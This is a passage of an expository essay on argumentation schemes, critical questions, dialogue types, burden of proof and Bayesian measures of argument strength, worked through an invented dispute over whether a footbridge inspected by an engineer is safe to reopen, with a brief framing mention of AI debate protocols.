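# Argumentation schemes and dialogue games for judging persuasive argument, and their bearing on AI debate

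## Arguments that stand until someone gives a reason against them

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support claims with reasons and how to tell good support from bad. It draws on philosophy, linguistics, law, psychology and computer science. Two of its main tools are the argumentation scheme and the dialogue game. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of everyday argument, such as argument from expert opinion, with its premises and conclusion spelled out and a set of questions for testing it. A dialogue game is a set of rules for an argument between two parties. The rules cover which moves each party may make, what each move commits the speaker to, and how the exchange ends. Philosophers developed both tools for arguments between people, and computer scientists have since adopted them. They also bear on AI debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing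 answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

Argumentation schemes and dialogue games both deal with arguments that fall short of proof. In an invented example, a footbridge is closed, and Ana says it is safe to reopen because Ruiz, the engineer who inspected it, says so. Ben doubts it. As they talk, it emerges that Ruiz examined the deck but not the foundations, and that the firm that built the bridge pays Ruiz.

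Ana had given Ben a decent reason before those two facts came out. It looks much weaker afterwards, although nobody has shown that the bridge is unsafe. An account of everyday argument has to explain both stages.

### Why validity is a poor test

The best-known standard in logic is deductive validity. An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. For example, if all humans are living beings and all living beings are mortal, then all humans are mortal. Valid arguments usually also have a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls monotonicity. If A and B together imply C, then A, B and any extra premise D also imply C. New information may show that a premise was false, but the conclusion would still follow from the premises.

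Ana's argument fails this test because Ruiz could be a competent engineer who inspected the bridge and sincerely calls it safe, and the bridge could still fall down. But the argument would also fail if Ruiz had checked every pile and had no tie to the builder, or if Ruiz were a dentist rather than an engineer. Ana and Ben care about the differences between these cases, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

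Ana's argument becomes valid if we add a premise she left unsaid, that whatever an inspecting engineer says about a bridge is true. But that premise is false, and Ben's doubts about Ruiz become doubts about the premise. If it is weakened to "is usually true", the conclusion no longer strictly follows. The problem is general. Blair (2007) observes in *The “Logic” of Informal Logic* that few arguments in public discourse are valid as people express them.

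A common textbook definition of a fallacy is an argument that seems valid but is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, this definition is too wide, because it counts good arguments that do not aim at deductive proof as fallacies. It is also too narrow, because it excludes begging the question, as in "The bridge is safe, therefore the bridge is safe," which is valid.

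Some philosophers still defend the older standard. Groarke argued in 2026 that validity should remain the primary test of an argument, and others hold that ordinary people reason deductively far more than critics allow. Their position is tenable if one accepts that all the arguing will be about premises. But testing for validity doesn't help answer the hard question in Ana's case, which is how far to trust this engineer on this bridge.

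### What a presumptive argument is

Ana's argument is a presumptive argument: it gives reason to accept its conclusion for now, until a good reason against it appears. Another word for such arguments is "defeasible". Walton, Reed and Macagno, in *Argumentation Schemes*, give the example of two hikers in Banff who come across some tracks. One of them says that they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have passed along the trail. The argument leans on a generalisation that has exceptions, since pranksters might have planted the tracks. Without any sign of a prank, it is reasonable to proceed on the assumption that there was a bear, and to drop the assumption if such a sign turns up. (Douglas Walton, the first of the three authors, was a Canadian philosopher who wrote or co-wrote more than fifty books, and his name recurs throughout this subject.)

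Walton's *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments* compares this standard with the two that logic textbooks usually teach. If an inference is valid, true premises rule out a false conclusion. If it is inductively strong, as a good generalisation from a sample is, true premises make a false conclusion improbable. Under the third standard, they make a false conclusion only implausible. For example, someone who sees a red marble on the floor beside a bag of red marbles infers that it came from the bag. This is a sensible guess given what the person knows, but a new fact about the room could overturn it.

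Walton, following the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, distinguishes "implausible" from "improbable" with a stock example from ancient Greece. A large man accuses a small man of starting a fight. The small man tells the jury it is implausible that he would attack someone so much stronger. The large man, in reply, calls it implausible that he would hit a smaller man, since he knew how bad it would look in court. Let S be the statement that the small man started the fight and L the statement that the large man did. Exactly one of them did, so pr(L) = 1 − pr(S), and S and L cannot both be improbable. Yet each man has made the charge against himself look implausible. On this view, a claim is plausible or implausible in light of the evidence offered on one side, and the evidence may be too thin to rule out either story.

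Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, would resist this. They treat the strength of every argument as a matter of probability, measured by how far the evidence should change a person's degree of belief in the claim, given their initial belief and the rival explanations. On this account the Greek fight is not very puzzling, because the two arguments push a single probability in opposite directions and leave the jury roughly where it began. That seems right as a description of what the jury should finally believe. But a single probability doesn't show which man has left a point unanswered, and while the argument is still going on, that determines who has to speak next.

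### What the other party asks

Argumentation theorists therefore describe presumptive arguments in terms of two roles. The proponent defends the claim at issue, and the opponent doubts or denies it. Ana is the proponent, and Ben is the opponent simply because he doubts her claim. He does not have to argue that the bridge is dangerous.

The proponent carries a burden of proof, which in its basic sense is the duty to back up a statement or retract it. In Walton's version, when the opponent asks for a justification, the proponent must give an argument at the very next move or retract. Asserting something creates this duty, but merely assuming it does not. Ana can say "suppose the foundations are sound" without having to defend it, though the assumption alone does not advance her case. Walton places presumption between assertion and assumption. The person who puts forward a presumption need not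 prove it, but has to drop it if the other side disproves it. For example, when someone has been missing for a fixed number of years without any evidence of being alive, courts presume the person dead for the purpose of settling the estate. They drop that conclusion if the person turns up alive.

The proponent puts forward a presumptive argument. If it fits a recognised pattern and the opponent accepts the premises, the opponent must provisionally accept the conclusion. The opponent may then ask a critical question about a way that arguments of that pattern can go wrong. If the proponent has no adequate answer, the argument defaults, in Walton and colleagues' term, and no longer supports its conclusion. A successful answer restores the argument's original weight.

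Ben asks whether Ruiz looked at the foundations, and the answer is no. Ana's reason now covers only part of the bridge, so she should stop relying on it for the whole bridge until she has more evidence, such as a second inspection. The news about who pays Ruiz is a separate worry because Ruiz might have had a motive to play down a fault, but Ben has proved nothing about the bridge in either case.

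Walton holds that asking the right question about an argument from expert opinion is enough to suspend acceptance of it. He contrasts this with an inductive argument, where asking whether the sample was large enough does not weaken a strong argument unless the critic produces evidence that it was too small. Later writers have found this too generous to the questioner, at least for some questions. It also invites abuse, because every answer can prompt another question, and Walton admits that it is hard to say when the opponent must give in. He replies that nobody can settle the worth of a presumptive argument until the dialogue closes, when an evaluator can weigh everything said on both sides. Much then depends on the rules for closing the dialogue.

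Walton lets the standing of an argument depend on a conversation, and others have proposed similar tests. Blair compared six accounts of reasoning that is neither deductive nor inductive, including Carl Wellman's on ethics, Rescher's on knowledge and John Pollock's on defeasible reasoning. In most of them, a step from premises to conclusion is good if it withstands criticism. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, since Walton drew on both Rescher and Pollock. The critic also need not always be a second person. Pollock asks what one reasoner may justifiably believe, and that reasoner has to deal with any counter-arguments that come up, whatever their source.

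### From Aristotle to Walton

The practice of testing claims by question and answer goes back at least to Plato's Academy. In the contests held there, as Krabbe and van Laar reconstruct them in *About Old and New Dialectic* (2007), the Answerer chose one of two contradictory statements to defend, and the Questioner tried to win admissions that implied the opposite statement. Aristotle wrote the theory of these contests in his *Topics* and *Sophistical Refutations*, where he already separated arguments that examine a claim to knowledge from merely contentious ones. Formal logic later came to dominate the field, and the study of bad arguments shrank to a short chapter in introductory textbooks. In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin called those chapters "debased, worn-out and dogmatic" and proposed using formal games to study arguments inside the dialogues in which people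 use them. Arthur Hastings had already listed common patterns of argument, with critical questions for each, in a doctoral thesis finished in 1963, but hardly anyone noticed it for years. Walton combined the two lines of work in the 1990s. He and Erik Krabbe published *Commitment in Dialogue*, on types of dialogue, in 1995, and he published his own book on presumptive argument, with some twenty-six schemes, the next year. From the late 1990s until his death in 2020, he worked closely with computer scientists and lawyers, who used his ideas to design software that argues and negotiates.

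### Six types of dialogue

If an argument's standing depends on the exchange around it, it matters what sort of exchange that is. Walton and Krabbe distinguished six main types. Each has a starting point and a goal that belongs to the exchange as a whole, and within it the participants pursue aims of their own, which may conflict. Walton, in *Informal Logic*, and Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *In Memoriam Douglas N. Walton*, summarise the types in much the same terms:

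| Type | Starting point | Goal of the dialogue | What each participant wants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinion | Resolve or clarify the issue | To persuade the other party |
| Inquiry | An open question that calls for proof | Prove or disprove a hypothesis | To find and verify evidence |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | Decide on the best available action | To influence or co-ordinate the decision |
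| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | A settlement both sides can live with | To get the most for oneself |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Exchange information | To gain, give or sometimes hide it |
| Eristic | Personal antagonism | Bring out what lies behind the conflict and reach some accommodation | To hit out at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

One footbridge could give rise to all six types of dialogue. Ana and Ben, who disagree about whether it is safe, are in a persuasion dialogue. If Ben rings Ruiz to ask which parts the inspection covered, he is seeking information. Surveyors who set out to establish whether the foundations have moved conduct an inquiry, in which they may rely only on what everyone involved accepts as known. A town council deliberates when it has to choose between reopening the bridge now and waiting. If the council and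 the builder haggle over who pays for another inspection, they negotiate, which they can do whatever they believe about the bridge. And if Ben tells Ana that she has always been gullible about experts, they are on their way to a quarrel, one form of eristic dialogue.

Whether a move is good depends on the type of dialogue. An offer to split the cost makes sense in a negotiation, but it is no reason to think a building's foundations are sound. Walton calls a change from one type of dialogue to another a dialectical shift, and it can do harm when one party doesn't notice it. Some shifts are for the better, as in his example of a divorcing couple who begin by bargaining over custody and end up discussing which of them would take better care of the children.

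The types are not as cleanly separated as they are in the table. Krabbe and van Laar single out examination, where one party tests what the other knows or can do, as when a layman questions an expert. The 1995 book counts it as a kind of inquiry. Walton later put the testing of experts under persuasion, and later still described it as a mixture of persuasion and information-seeking. The classification matters for Ben because he would be conducting an examination if he cross-examined Ruiz. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst founded a rival school in the Netherlands, pragma-dialectics, which judges arguments in every field against one ideal, the critical discussion. This ideal is close to Walton's persuasion dialogue. Walton thought a single ideal was inadequate for exchanges with such different purposes, although he called persuasion dialogue the most important of the six types for judging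 arguments.

### Convincing the other party and convincing a judge

In a persuasion dialogue, Walton writes, each participant's main method is to prove a thesis from what the other participant concedes, so Ana has to find premises that Ben accepts. If Ben does not grant that Ruiz's word counts as evidence about the foundations, she cannot use it against him, even if it would persuade someone else. She can bring in outside evidence, such as a second engineer's report, but she can use it as a premise only once he accepts it. Ben must answer her questions helpfully and honestly so that she can find out what he accepts.

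If Ana and Ben argue in front of the town council, they are in what Walton calls a forensic debate, in which a judge or an audience decides who argued better. Ana no longer needs Ben to concede anything. She needs the council to prefer her case. Walton ranks the debate above the quarrel because the decision lies with a third party who is not the target of the personal attacks, and because some debates have rules against the worst of these attacks. But he thinks poorly of it as a model of reasoning. The rules are often permissive, audiences may admire a fallacious move as good tactics, and a debater wins by appearing to have the better argument. Ana might win by remarking that Ben complains about everything, or Ben might win by bringing up the builder's money at every turn and never mentioning that Ruiz did examine the deck, and the council would learn nothing about the foundations from either.

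## Argumentation schemes and the critical questions that test them

Ana's argument for reopening the footbridge follows a common pattern, in which something is taken to be true because an expert says so. Such arguments tend to fail in the same few ways. For example, the expert may know about a different subject or may never have looked at the thing in question. An argumentation scheme describes a pattern like this one, and its critical questions cover the usual failings, so a critic can use the same questions to test any expert and any claim.

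### Argument from expert opinion

Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, set out the scheme for argument from expert opinion as follows:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in subject domain S, which contains proposition A.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

In Ana's argument, E is Ruiz, S is bridge engineering, and A is the statement that the footbridge is safe to reopen. Walton attaches six critical questions to the scheme:

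| Name | Question | What Ben could ask about Ruiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | Is Ruiz a qualified engineer with a good record of inspecting bridges? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Does Ruiz know about foundations in a riverbed, or only about decks? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did Ruiz write "the bridge is safe" or "I found no fault in the deck"? |
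| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Would Ruiz play down a fault to please a client? |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other engineers who know the bridge agree? |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | What did Ruiz examine before calling the bridge safe? |

Two facts emerged as Ana and Ben talked. The unexamined foundations bear on the backup evidence question, and the builder's money bears on the trustworthiness question.

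The questions test different parts of the argument. If Ruiz knows nothing about foundations, the major premise is false for the part of the bridge that matters most. If Ruiz only wrote that the deck had no faults, the minor premise is false, because Ana has applied a statement about the deck to the whole bridge. With the expertise, trustworthiness and backup evidence questions, Ben can grant both premises and still doubt the conclusion. Ruiz may be an expert who called the bridge safe without good grounds. A counter-argument against the step from premises to conclusion is called an undercutter, while one against the conclusion itself is called a rebuttal. The consistency question can lead to both. If a second engineer calls the bridge dangerous, Ben has a reason to doubt Ruiz's judgement and a direct reason to think the bridge is unsafe.

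The six questions overlap a little. Godden and Walton mention bias under the expertise question, although the builder's money seems to fit at least as well under trustworthiness. The overlap does no harm as long as Ben doesn't count the same worry twice.

### Three more schemes

The town council has to decide what to do, so it needs a scheme for practical reasoning, in which someone argues from a goal to an action. Suppose the council wants children to be able to walk to the school across the river by September. Godden and Walton analyse a version of the scheme with five premises. The council has this goal. As far as it knows, it must take at least one of several steps to reach the goal, such as reopening the footbridge or putting up a temporary one. It has picked reopening the footbridge as the most acceptable step. It knows of no unchangeable obstacle. And it would rather reopen the bridge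 and reach the goal than do neither. The conclusion is that the council ought to reopen the bridge.

Five questions go with the scheme. Are there other means to the goal? Is the chosen means acceptable, or the best? Is it possible? Does it have bad side effects? Does the council have other goals that conflict with this goal? Sometimes a question is enough to defeat the argument without any evidence from the critic, because it may make the council realise that it had overlooked the ferry. Ana and Ben's dispute falls under side effects, since the reopened bridge could collapse with people on it.

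An argument from consequences starts from the premise that an action will have good (or bad) consequences and concludes that someone should (or should not) take it. A shopkeeper might argue that the council should reopen the bridge because the shops on the far bank will otherwise lose trade. The usual critical questions are how likely the consequences are, what evidence there is that they will follow, and whether there are opposing consequences to consider.

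The shopkeeper's argument is a reason to reopen the bridge, though perhaps not a sufficient one, but it is no reason to believe that the bridge is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with threats. If someone threatens to evict you unless you join a demonstration, you have a reason to join it. If they threaten to evict you unless you believe that a certain candidate is the best for public office, the threat is not evidence that the belief is true.

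In an attack on the person, a critic argues against a claim by pointing to a fault in whoever made it, such as bad character, a selfish interest in the claim, or a failure to follow their own advice. Walton treats these attacks, all of which textbooks used to list as fallacies, as arguments that can be reasonable. For the basic version, he asks whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters to the issue in this type of dialogue, and whether the critic wants the other side's argument rejected outright or only given less weight.

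Ben attacks Ruiz personally when he brings up the builder's money. The attack is relevant because Ana has offered nothing except Ruiz's word. If Ruiz had published measurements of every pile, Ben could check them, whoever had paid for them. Calling Ana a liar would matter only if Ben doubted that she was reporting Ruiz correctly, because she isn't asking him to rely on her own knowledge of bridges.

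A successful attack on Ruiz lets Ben conclude that Ruiz's word should count for less, but not that the bridge is unsafe. The logician Wesley Salmon gave a demanding version of the scheme in a 1963 textbook, which Hansen (2010) reproduces in *Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic*: if the vast majority of a person's statements on a subject are false, and p is one of those statements, then p is false. Very few people have such a bad record. Even an engineer who calls every bridge safe to please clients will be right about all the safe ones.

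### Reaching a verdict

The method for judging an argument is to identify its scheme, ask the scheme's critical questions, and see whether the presumption in favour of the conclusion still holds given the answers. Walton's possible verdicts are "correct", "weak" and "fallacious". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains them with a shortened list of questions for arguments from expert opinion, one for each premise: whether the source is really an expert in the subject, and whether they made the statement in a professional capacity. If the answer to both is yes, the argument is correct, meaning that it creates a presumption. If one of the questions has no clear answer, the argument is weak. If the answer to either is no, the presumption is gone and the argument is bad.

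Walton calls a bad argument a fallacy only if it also has "a semblance of correctness" in its context and seriously obstructs the goal of the dialogue. A list of critical questions is therefore not enough to settle whether someone is misusing a scheme or just making a mistake with it.

Ana's argument was correct when she first gave it. If Ben had heard only a rumour, which nobody could confirm, that the builder pays Ruiz, the argument would have become weak. Once it is clear that Ruiz never looked at the foundations, the argument is bad for the safety of the whole bridge but still correct for the safety of the deck. If Ana keeps describing the inspection as if it had covered everything, and Ben is close to believing her, the argument is fallacious. Each verdict applies to one use of an argument at one point in the exchange, and "correct" does not mean that the conclusion is true.

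Identifying an argument's scheme can be hard. The philosopher Robert Pinto objects that we can match an argument to a scheme only after we have filled in its unstated premises, so we cannot use the scheme to fill them in. Godden and Walton partly agree, but reply that an analyst can treat the scheme as a hypothesis about what the speaker means. The analyst starts from the words and the situation, finds a scheme that fits, and checks whether the speaker would accept the premises it adds. If Ana would deny that she is relying on Ruiz's expertise, perhaps because she has read the measurements herself, she is making some other argument and the six questions don't apply.

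### Where the questions get their authority

Blair admired Walton's project, but in *Walton’s Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) he complained that much was missing from it. Walton had only listed some questions under each scheme. Blair asked whether the schemes describe how people argue or prescribe how to argue well. Descriptions would have no authority, because people often argue badly, while prescriptions would require an explanation of why anyone should follow them.

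Blair's own explanation starts from consistency. Suppose Ben accepts Ana's premises and agrees that experts are generally a good guide, but still denies that the bridge is plausibly safe, without suggesting anything unusual about this case. Ben is acting as though this case were an exception, with no evidence that it is. Blair thinks this is irrational in a way similar to contradicting himself, although it isn't a contradiction, since the case might be an exception.

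This still leaves open why experts are a good guide, and Blair holds that each scheme needs its own justification. For expert opinion, he argues that being an expert involves having knowledge, and nobody can know something false, so what experts say is connected to what is true. For some arguments from analogy, the justification is fairness. Suppose a driver stopped for speeding tells a police officer that other drivers were going faster and did not get tickets. The driver is appealing to the principle that similar cases deserve similar treatment. The officer answers, "You are the one I caught," claiming a relevant difference between the cases.

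On this account, the critical questions concern when the premises fail to support the conclusion. A dishonest expert may know the truth and not tell it, so the questions should cover trustworthiness. Blair admits that his account of expertise is drastically oversimplified. It shows that experts are right about some things in their field, but not how often they are right, which Ben needs to know.

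Godden and Walton, answering a later version of Blair's paper, derive the questions from a general test for good arguments. The premises must be acceptable and relevant to the conclusion, and must give sufficient reason to accept it. A critical question is legitimate if it tests one of these requirements, and it belongs to a particular scheme if it checks for a common way that arguments of that pattern fail. Godden and Walton accept that this makes the questions unnecessary, since an argument that passes the general test is good whether or not anyone has a list, but they defend the lists as useful. It is hard to answer "Is the reason sufficient?" without some idea of what to look for, and much easier to answer a specific question such as "Did Ruiz examine the foundations?"

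Pinto thinks that the schemes themselves have no authority. Some arguments fit a recognised scheme but create no presumption, because a premise is unacceptable or the generalisation behind it is poor. Godden and Walton reply that the same is true of deductively valid forms. A valid argument can have a false premise or be circular, but logicians still regard validity as a standard. The reply would be more effective if Pinto treated valid forms differently, but, as Godden and Walton note, he seems willing to accept that they are in the same position.

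Pinto also gives the example of a gold ring, which Hansen discusses. A customer in a shop may reasonably decide from certain signs that a ring is gold, but a court hearing an insurance claim about the same ring would want an expert instead. So an argument from sign creates a presumption in the shop but not in the court. A defender of Walton could reply that the shop and the court are holding different types of dialogue, with different standards. Hansen finds this inadequate because some arguments from sign are stronger than some arguments from expert opinion, and an assessor has to examine the particular arguments to find out which. An assessor can therefore use a scheme to identify the kind of argument, but needs the answers to the critical questions to judge its strength.

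That makes the questions important, and Walton's lists of them are uneven. Hansen reviewed the schemes in two of Walton's books, from 1996 and 2006, and found that only about a third came with a question about whether the premises give enough support. Many had no question about facts that would defeat the argument, even though Walton's approach assumes that such facts may turn up. Fewer than half included the generalisation on which the argument depends. The expert opinion scheme above, for example, has no premise that experts are usually right about their own subject. Hansen regards these as repairable faults.

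### Incomplete lists and overlapping schemes

Suppose Ruiz is a competent, honest foundation specialist who examined every pile and called the bridge safe in writing, and three other engineers agree. Ana can answer all six questions. But the inspection was in March, and in April a flood scoured the riverbed. None of the six questions covers changes since the expert's inspection.

We could add a seventh question, but the list would never be complete. Godden and Walton accept this. They think a bad answer to any question defeats an argument, but good answers to all of them don't establish it, because the list covers only the common failings. Blair had written that there is no reason whatever to deny the conclusion once the answers show that no rebutting condition applies. That is right if the questions cover every rebutting condition, but the flood example shows that they may not.

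Godden and Walton conclude that an evaluation can be finished only relative to a fixed body of information. The same is true of most scientific conclusions. Because of this limit, the significance of an argument's passing every critical question depends on how good the list of questions is. Someone also has to decide when the questioning may stop, and Godden and Walton settle that with the burden of proof, meaning rules about who has to answer whom.

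Another difficulty Blair raises is that an argument can fit more than one scheme. In his example, he complains about his aching knee, and June tells him to take ibuprofen because his doctor prescribed it. Her argument fits a scheme about doctors: D prescribed treatment T for a patient's condition, and D is an authority on such treatments and on this patient, so the patient should take T. It also fits a more general scheme about anyone with relevant authority: D prescribed action A to solve a problem, and D is an authority on dealing with it, so one should do A. Blair asks which level of generality is right and leaves the answer to others.

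The choice of scheme can affect the assessment. The medical scheme would naturally include a question about whether the patient has a condition that makes the drug dangerous. The general scheme might not, so an assessor using it could approve an argument that someone using the medical scheme would reject.

Godden and Walton reply that there is no single correct classification, because different purposes call for different ones. Existing lists do vary. The pragma-dialectical school recognises three basic schemes, while Walton and colleagues collected sixty-five. Their reply answers the theoretical worry, but it doesn't tell an assessor which questions to ask June. The assessor could sensibly ask the questions from every scheme that fits, since a real weakness in an argument remains one however the argument is classified, but this makes the list of questions longer. Hansen thinks that with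 too few schemes, some arguments will fit none of them, and with too many, an assessor is more likely to pick the wrong one. He already finds the method cumbersome, because its users have to learn dozens of schemes, several questions for each, and the types of dialogue. He expects a shared list to help different people reach the same verdict, but he reports no trial that tested this.

Ana's argument also fits two schemes. Ruiz's statement that the bridge is safe is a sign that it is safe, much as tracks in the snow are a sign of a bear. The scheme for argument from sign has two critical questions, which Walton took from Hastings: how strong is the correlation between the sign and what it indicates, and would something else better account for the sign? In Ana's case, the questions are how often Ruiz calls a bridge safe when it is safe, and how often he does so for some other reason, such as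 not having looked underneath. These questions are about frequencies, and a list of critical questions provides no method for turning the answers into a verdict on how strong the argument is.

### Strength as a change in probability

The main rival to Walton's approach provides such a measure. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how far an argument should change someone's belief. It treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so a statement about a single bridge can have one.

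Let "report" stand for Ruiz's saying that the bridge is safe. Bayes' theorem then states:

pr(safe | report) = pr(report | safe) × pr(safe) ÷ [pr(report | safe) × pr(safe) + pr(report | unsafe) × pr(unsafe)]

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose that, before hearing from Ruiz, Ben thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the bridge is safe. If it is safe, there is a 0.95 chance that Ruiz will say so. If it is unsafe, there is a 0.2 chance that Ruiz would miss the fault in a full inspection and call the bridge safe.

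Of 1,000 bridges like this one, 600 would be safe and 400 unsafe. Ruiz would call 570 of the safe bridges safe, along with 80 of the unsafe ones. So of the 650 bridges Ruiz calls safe, 570 are safe, or about 0.88. If Ruiz says this bridge is safe, Ben should therefore raise his probability that it is from 0.6 to about 0.88.

If Ruiz examined only the deck, Ruiz would miss most faults in the foundations, and the chance of Ruiz calling an unsafe bridge safe might be 0.7. Ruiz would then call 280 of the 400 unsafe bridges safe, so only 570 of the 850 bridges Ruiz calls safe would be safe, a proportion of about 0.67. If Ruiz were as likely to call an unsafe bridge safe as a safe one, the report would be no evidence that the bridge is safe.

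| Chance that Ruiz calls an unsafe bridge safe | 0.95 divided by that chance | Probability that the bridge is safe, after the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 |

The middle column gives the likelihood ratio, which is one way to measure the force of an argument. Force is separate from how convinced someone ends up. A person who was already 0.9 sure that the bridge was safe would be 0.92 sure after the deck-only report. That is higher than the 0.88 Ben reaches after a full inspection, even though the deck-only report is the weaker argument. The distinction also explains what is wrong with "The bridge is safe, therefore the bridge is safe," which has no force because it cannot change anyone's belief.

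People who start from different beliefs can therefore agree about how strong an argument is. If Ana starts at 0.6 and Ben at 0.3, the deck-only report raises her probability to 0.67 and his to 0.37. They still disagree about the bridge, but they should agree that the report is weak. If they don't, they must disagree about how reliable Ruiz is, and they can argue about that.

Hahn and Oaksford use the same method to explain why an argument of a given form can be good in one case and bad in another. An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is weak. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects appeared in proper tests" has a similar structure but is much stronger, because proper tests would probably have revealed a toxic effect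 if there were one. Likewise, the failure to find a crack in the footbridge is evidence that there isn't one if someone has looked with the right equipment.

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, tested whether ordinary people judge such arguments in this way. Participants read short conversations in which a speaker argued either that a drug had side effects, because experiments had found them, or that it did not, because experiments had failed to find them. The conversations also varied in whether the speaker cited one experiment or fifty, and in how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. Participants then judged how convinced the listener should be. They rated the positive arguments as stronger than the negative ones, but they did not dismiss the negative ones as fallacies, and they gave more credit to fifty experiments than to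 one. Prior belief also affected their ratings. These results match the theory's predictions, but they show only that people's judgements move in the same direction as the formula, not that those judgements are correct.

The strength of an argument from consequences also depends on how good or bad the outcome would be. Hahn and Oaksford compare two arguments against legalising cannabis, one that it will increase heroin use and another that it will make more people listen to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, the heroin argument would be much stronger, because its outcome is worse. How bad the outcome would be matters to the council too, because a 0.88 chance that a footbridge is safe leaves a 0.12 chance that it isn't, and no council should let children onto it at those odds.

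Walton objects that in most arguments nobody can supply exact probabilities. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers express uncertainty and need not be precise. We can use just five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain", or try a range and see whether the answer changes. In the footbridge case, if the chance that Ruiz would call an unsafe bridge safe is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the final probability that the bridge is safe is between 0.70 and 0.64, and the council should order another inspection either way. Their reply seems to me a good one only where the decision is the same across the range.

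Walton has also favoured a different rule for plausibility, named after Theophrastus, under which the conclusion of a chain of deductive steps is at least as plausible as the weakest link. Hahn and Oaksford's counterexample is a physicist who sees three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber and concludes that electrons exist, because electrons leave such tracks. The claim that electrons made these tracks presupposes that electrons exist, so this link in the argument can never be more probable than the conclusion. Under the rule, the experiment could therefore never strengthen anyone's belief in electrons, though it can under Bayes' theorem.

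### What the questions add to the calculation

Ben replaces 0.2 with 0.7 because he asks the backup evidence question. Bayes' theorem alone would not have led him to ask about the foundations, and he could have put 0.2 into the formula, calculated correctly, and got a badly misleading 0.88. The trustworthiness question can change the same number. If the builder's money makes Ruiz a little more willing to overlook a fault, the chance might rise from 0.7 to 0.8, and the final probability would fall to 0.64. By asking the opinion question, Ben checks that he is using the right evidence, since "the deck has no faults" and "the bridge is safe" are different reports.

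The consistency question brings in new evidence. Suppose a second engineer examines the whole bridge, independently of Ruiz, and is as reliable as we first took Ruiz to be. If this engineer also calls the bridge safe, the probability rises from 0.67 to about 0.91. If the engineer calls it unsafe, the probability drops to about 0.11. The list of questions correctly includes the second opinion, but Ben could not tell from the list that it should matter so much more than the builder's money.

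So the questions don't give us the prior probability, the size of any change, or a way to combine several partly satisfactory answers. Someone has to estimate these from what they know about bridges and engineers. The formula also can't generate the list of things to investigate. Hahn and Oaksford accept that discussion would still need rules even with a perfect measure of strength, because if one side can silence the other, the strongest argument may never come up. They claim only a promising start on a theory of argument strength.

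### Is the purpose of an argument to justify belief?

John Biro and Harvey Siegel have a more basic objection to judging arguments by how they fare in a dialogue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the central purpose of an argument is to take people from what they know or justifiably believe to something they do not yet know or justifiably believe. On their view, an argument that cannot do this is defective, even if the other party accepts it.

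One of Biro's examples is a valid argument with two premises, that every member of a certain committee went to Eton and that Fortesque is a member. It concludes that Fortesque went to Eton. If the only way to establish the first premise is to check every member, one must already know that Fortesque went to Eton, and the argument begs the question. If the committee has a bylaw that admits only people who went to Eton, the first premise has independent support and the argument is fine. Biro and Siegel say that an evaluator should look at how someone could come to know the premises, which differs between the two cases even though the wording is the same.

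The bridge example illustrates the objection. Suppose Ben is in a hurry and never asks about the foundations. Ana has left no question unanswered, so it seems he ought to accept her conclusion. But her evidence is no better than if he had asked and received a bad answer, since its quality surely doesn't depend on how alert he is.

Godden and Walton's reply partly concedes the objection. They hold that an argument is acceptable only if its proponent can in principle answer the critical questions, whether or not anyone asks them. On this view, Ana's argument for the whole bridge was defective all along, and Ben merely failed to find out. Godden and Walton add that nobody can discover such a defect from the argument's form, because it depends on information about the particular case, and asking is the best way to bring that information out. The dialogue is then a way of finding out how good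 the evidence is, and Biro and Siegel need not object to that.

The pragma-dialecticians disagree with Biro and Siegel more deeply. They think the purpose of argument is to resolve a difference of opinion, and that a fallacy breaks the rules for doing so reasonably. It might seem that two people who both trust Ruiz could follow all the rules and reach agreement, yet still know nothing about the foundations. The pragma-dialecticians can reply that these two have broken the rule that requires them to apply argumentation schemes correctly. But then the rule requires good evidence as well as agreement, which is what Biro and Siegel were asking for.

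## Who must prove what once a question is asked

Ben can ask all six critical questions about Ruiz in half a minute. If each question suspends Ana's argument until she answers it, he can too easily stall an engineer's signed report, without knowing anything about bridges or about Ruiz. If a question counts only when Ben has evidence behind it, the rule hardly tests Ana's argument. Asking what Ruiz examined has no effect, because Ruiz has the inspection notes and Ben does not, so the argument stands even if there was no inspection.

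### Two theories of what a question does

Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, report that the early literature attached no burden of proof to asking a critical question, and they set against this a newer view, on which some questions carry a burden of their own. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, gave the two positions names. On the shifting burden theory, the proponent must answer any critical question, and the argument fails if no adequate answer comes. On the backup evidence theory, a question has no such effect until the asker supports it with some evidence. (This theory is about all critical questions, and not only the one that Walton calls the backup evidence question.)

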